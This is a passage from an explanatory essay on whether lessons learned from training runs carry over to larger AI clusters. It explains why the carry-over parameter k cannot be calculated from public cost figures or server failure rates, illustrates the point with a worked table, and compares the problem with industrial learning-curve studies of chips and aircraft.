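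Only the pattern transfers to AI training, not the factor of 3.5. Labs can test many design choices cheaply on small models, which reactor builders could not do in the same way. Labs can also stop a run and return to a checkpoint, while a builder who finds a mistake in a finished structure may have to tear it out.

### Why nobody can calculate k for AI training

Public cost figures for training runs are scattered and measure different things. DeepSeek's figure for V3 and the *Wall Street Journal*'s general estimate for a six-month run are not part of any series in which a lab reports the cost of successive runs in the same way.

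Failure rates are a better substitute, because engineers can count failures in much the same way on every cluster. But they also lack an essential number. Suppose a lab has experience equivalent to 30 units, learns at 20% per doubling and has 6 failures per 1,000 servers a day when it starts using a larger cluster. The value of k then depends on how many failures a lab with no experience would have had on that cluster:

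| Failures without experience | Implied carry-over (k) |
|---|---|
| 18 | about 1 |
| 12 | about 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 |

The same observation is consistent with experience carrying over fully, partly or not at all. Meta's per-server rates on three clusters are also consistent with all three possibilities, and it is unclear whether Meta measured the rate on the largest cluster.

The industrial studies could avoid this problem because they had comparisons. Irwin and Klenow had data on experienced firms and newcomers making the same chip, and Benkard had data on two versions of an aircraft that Lockheed built side by side for years. The nearest equivalent in AI would be failure records from an experienced lab and a new one, on clusters of the same size with the same chips. xAI, the newcomer with the largest cluster, has published no failure rate.
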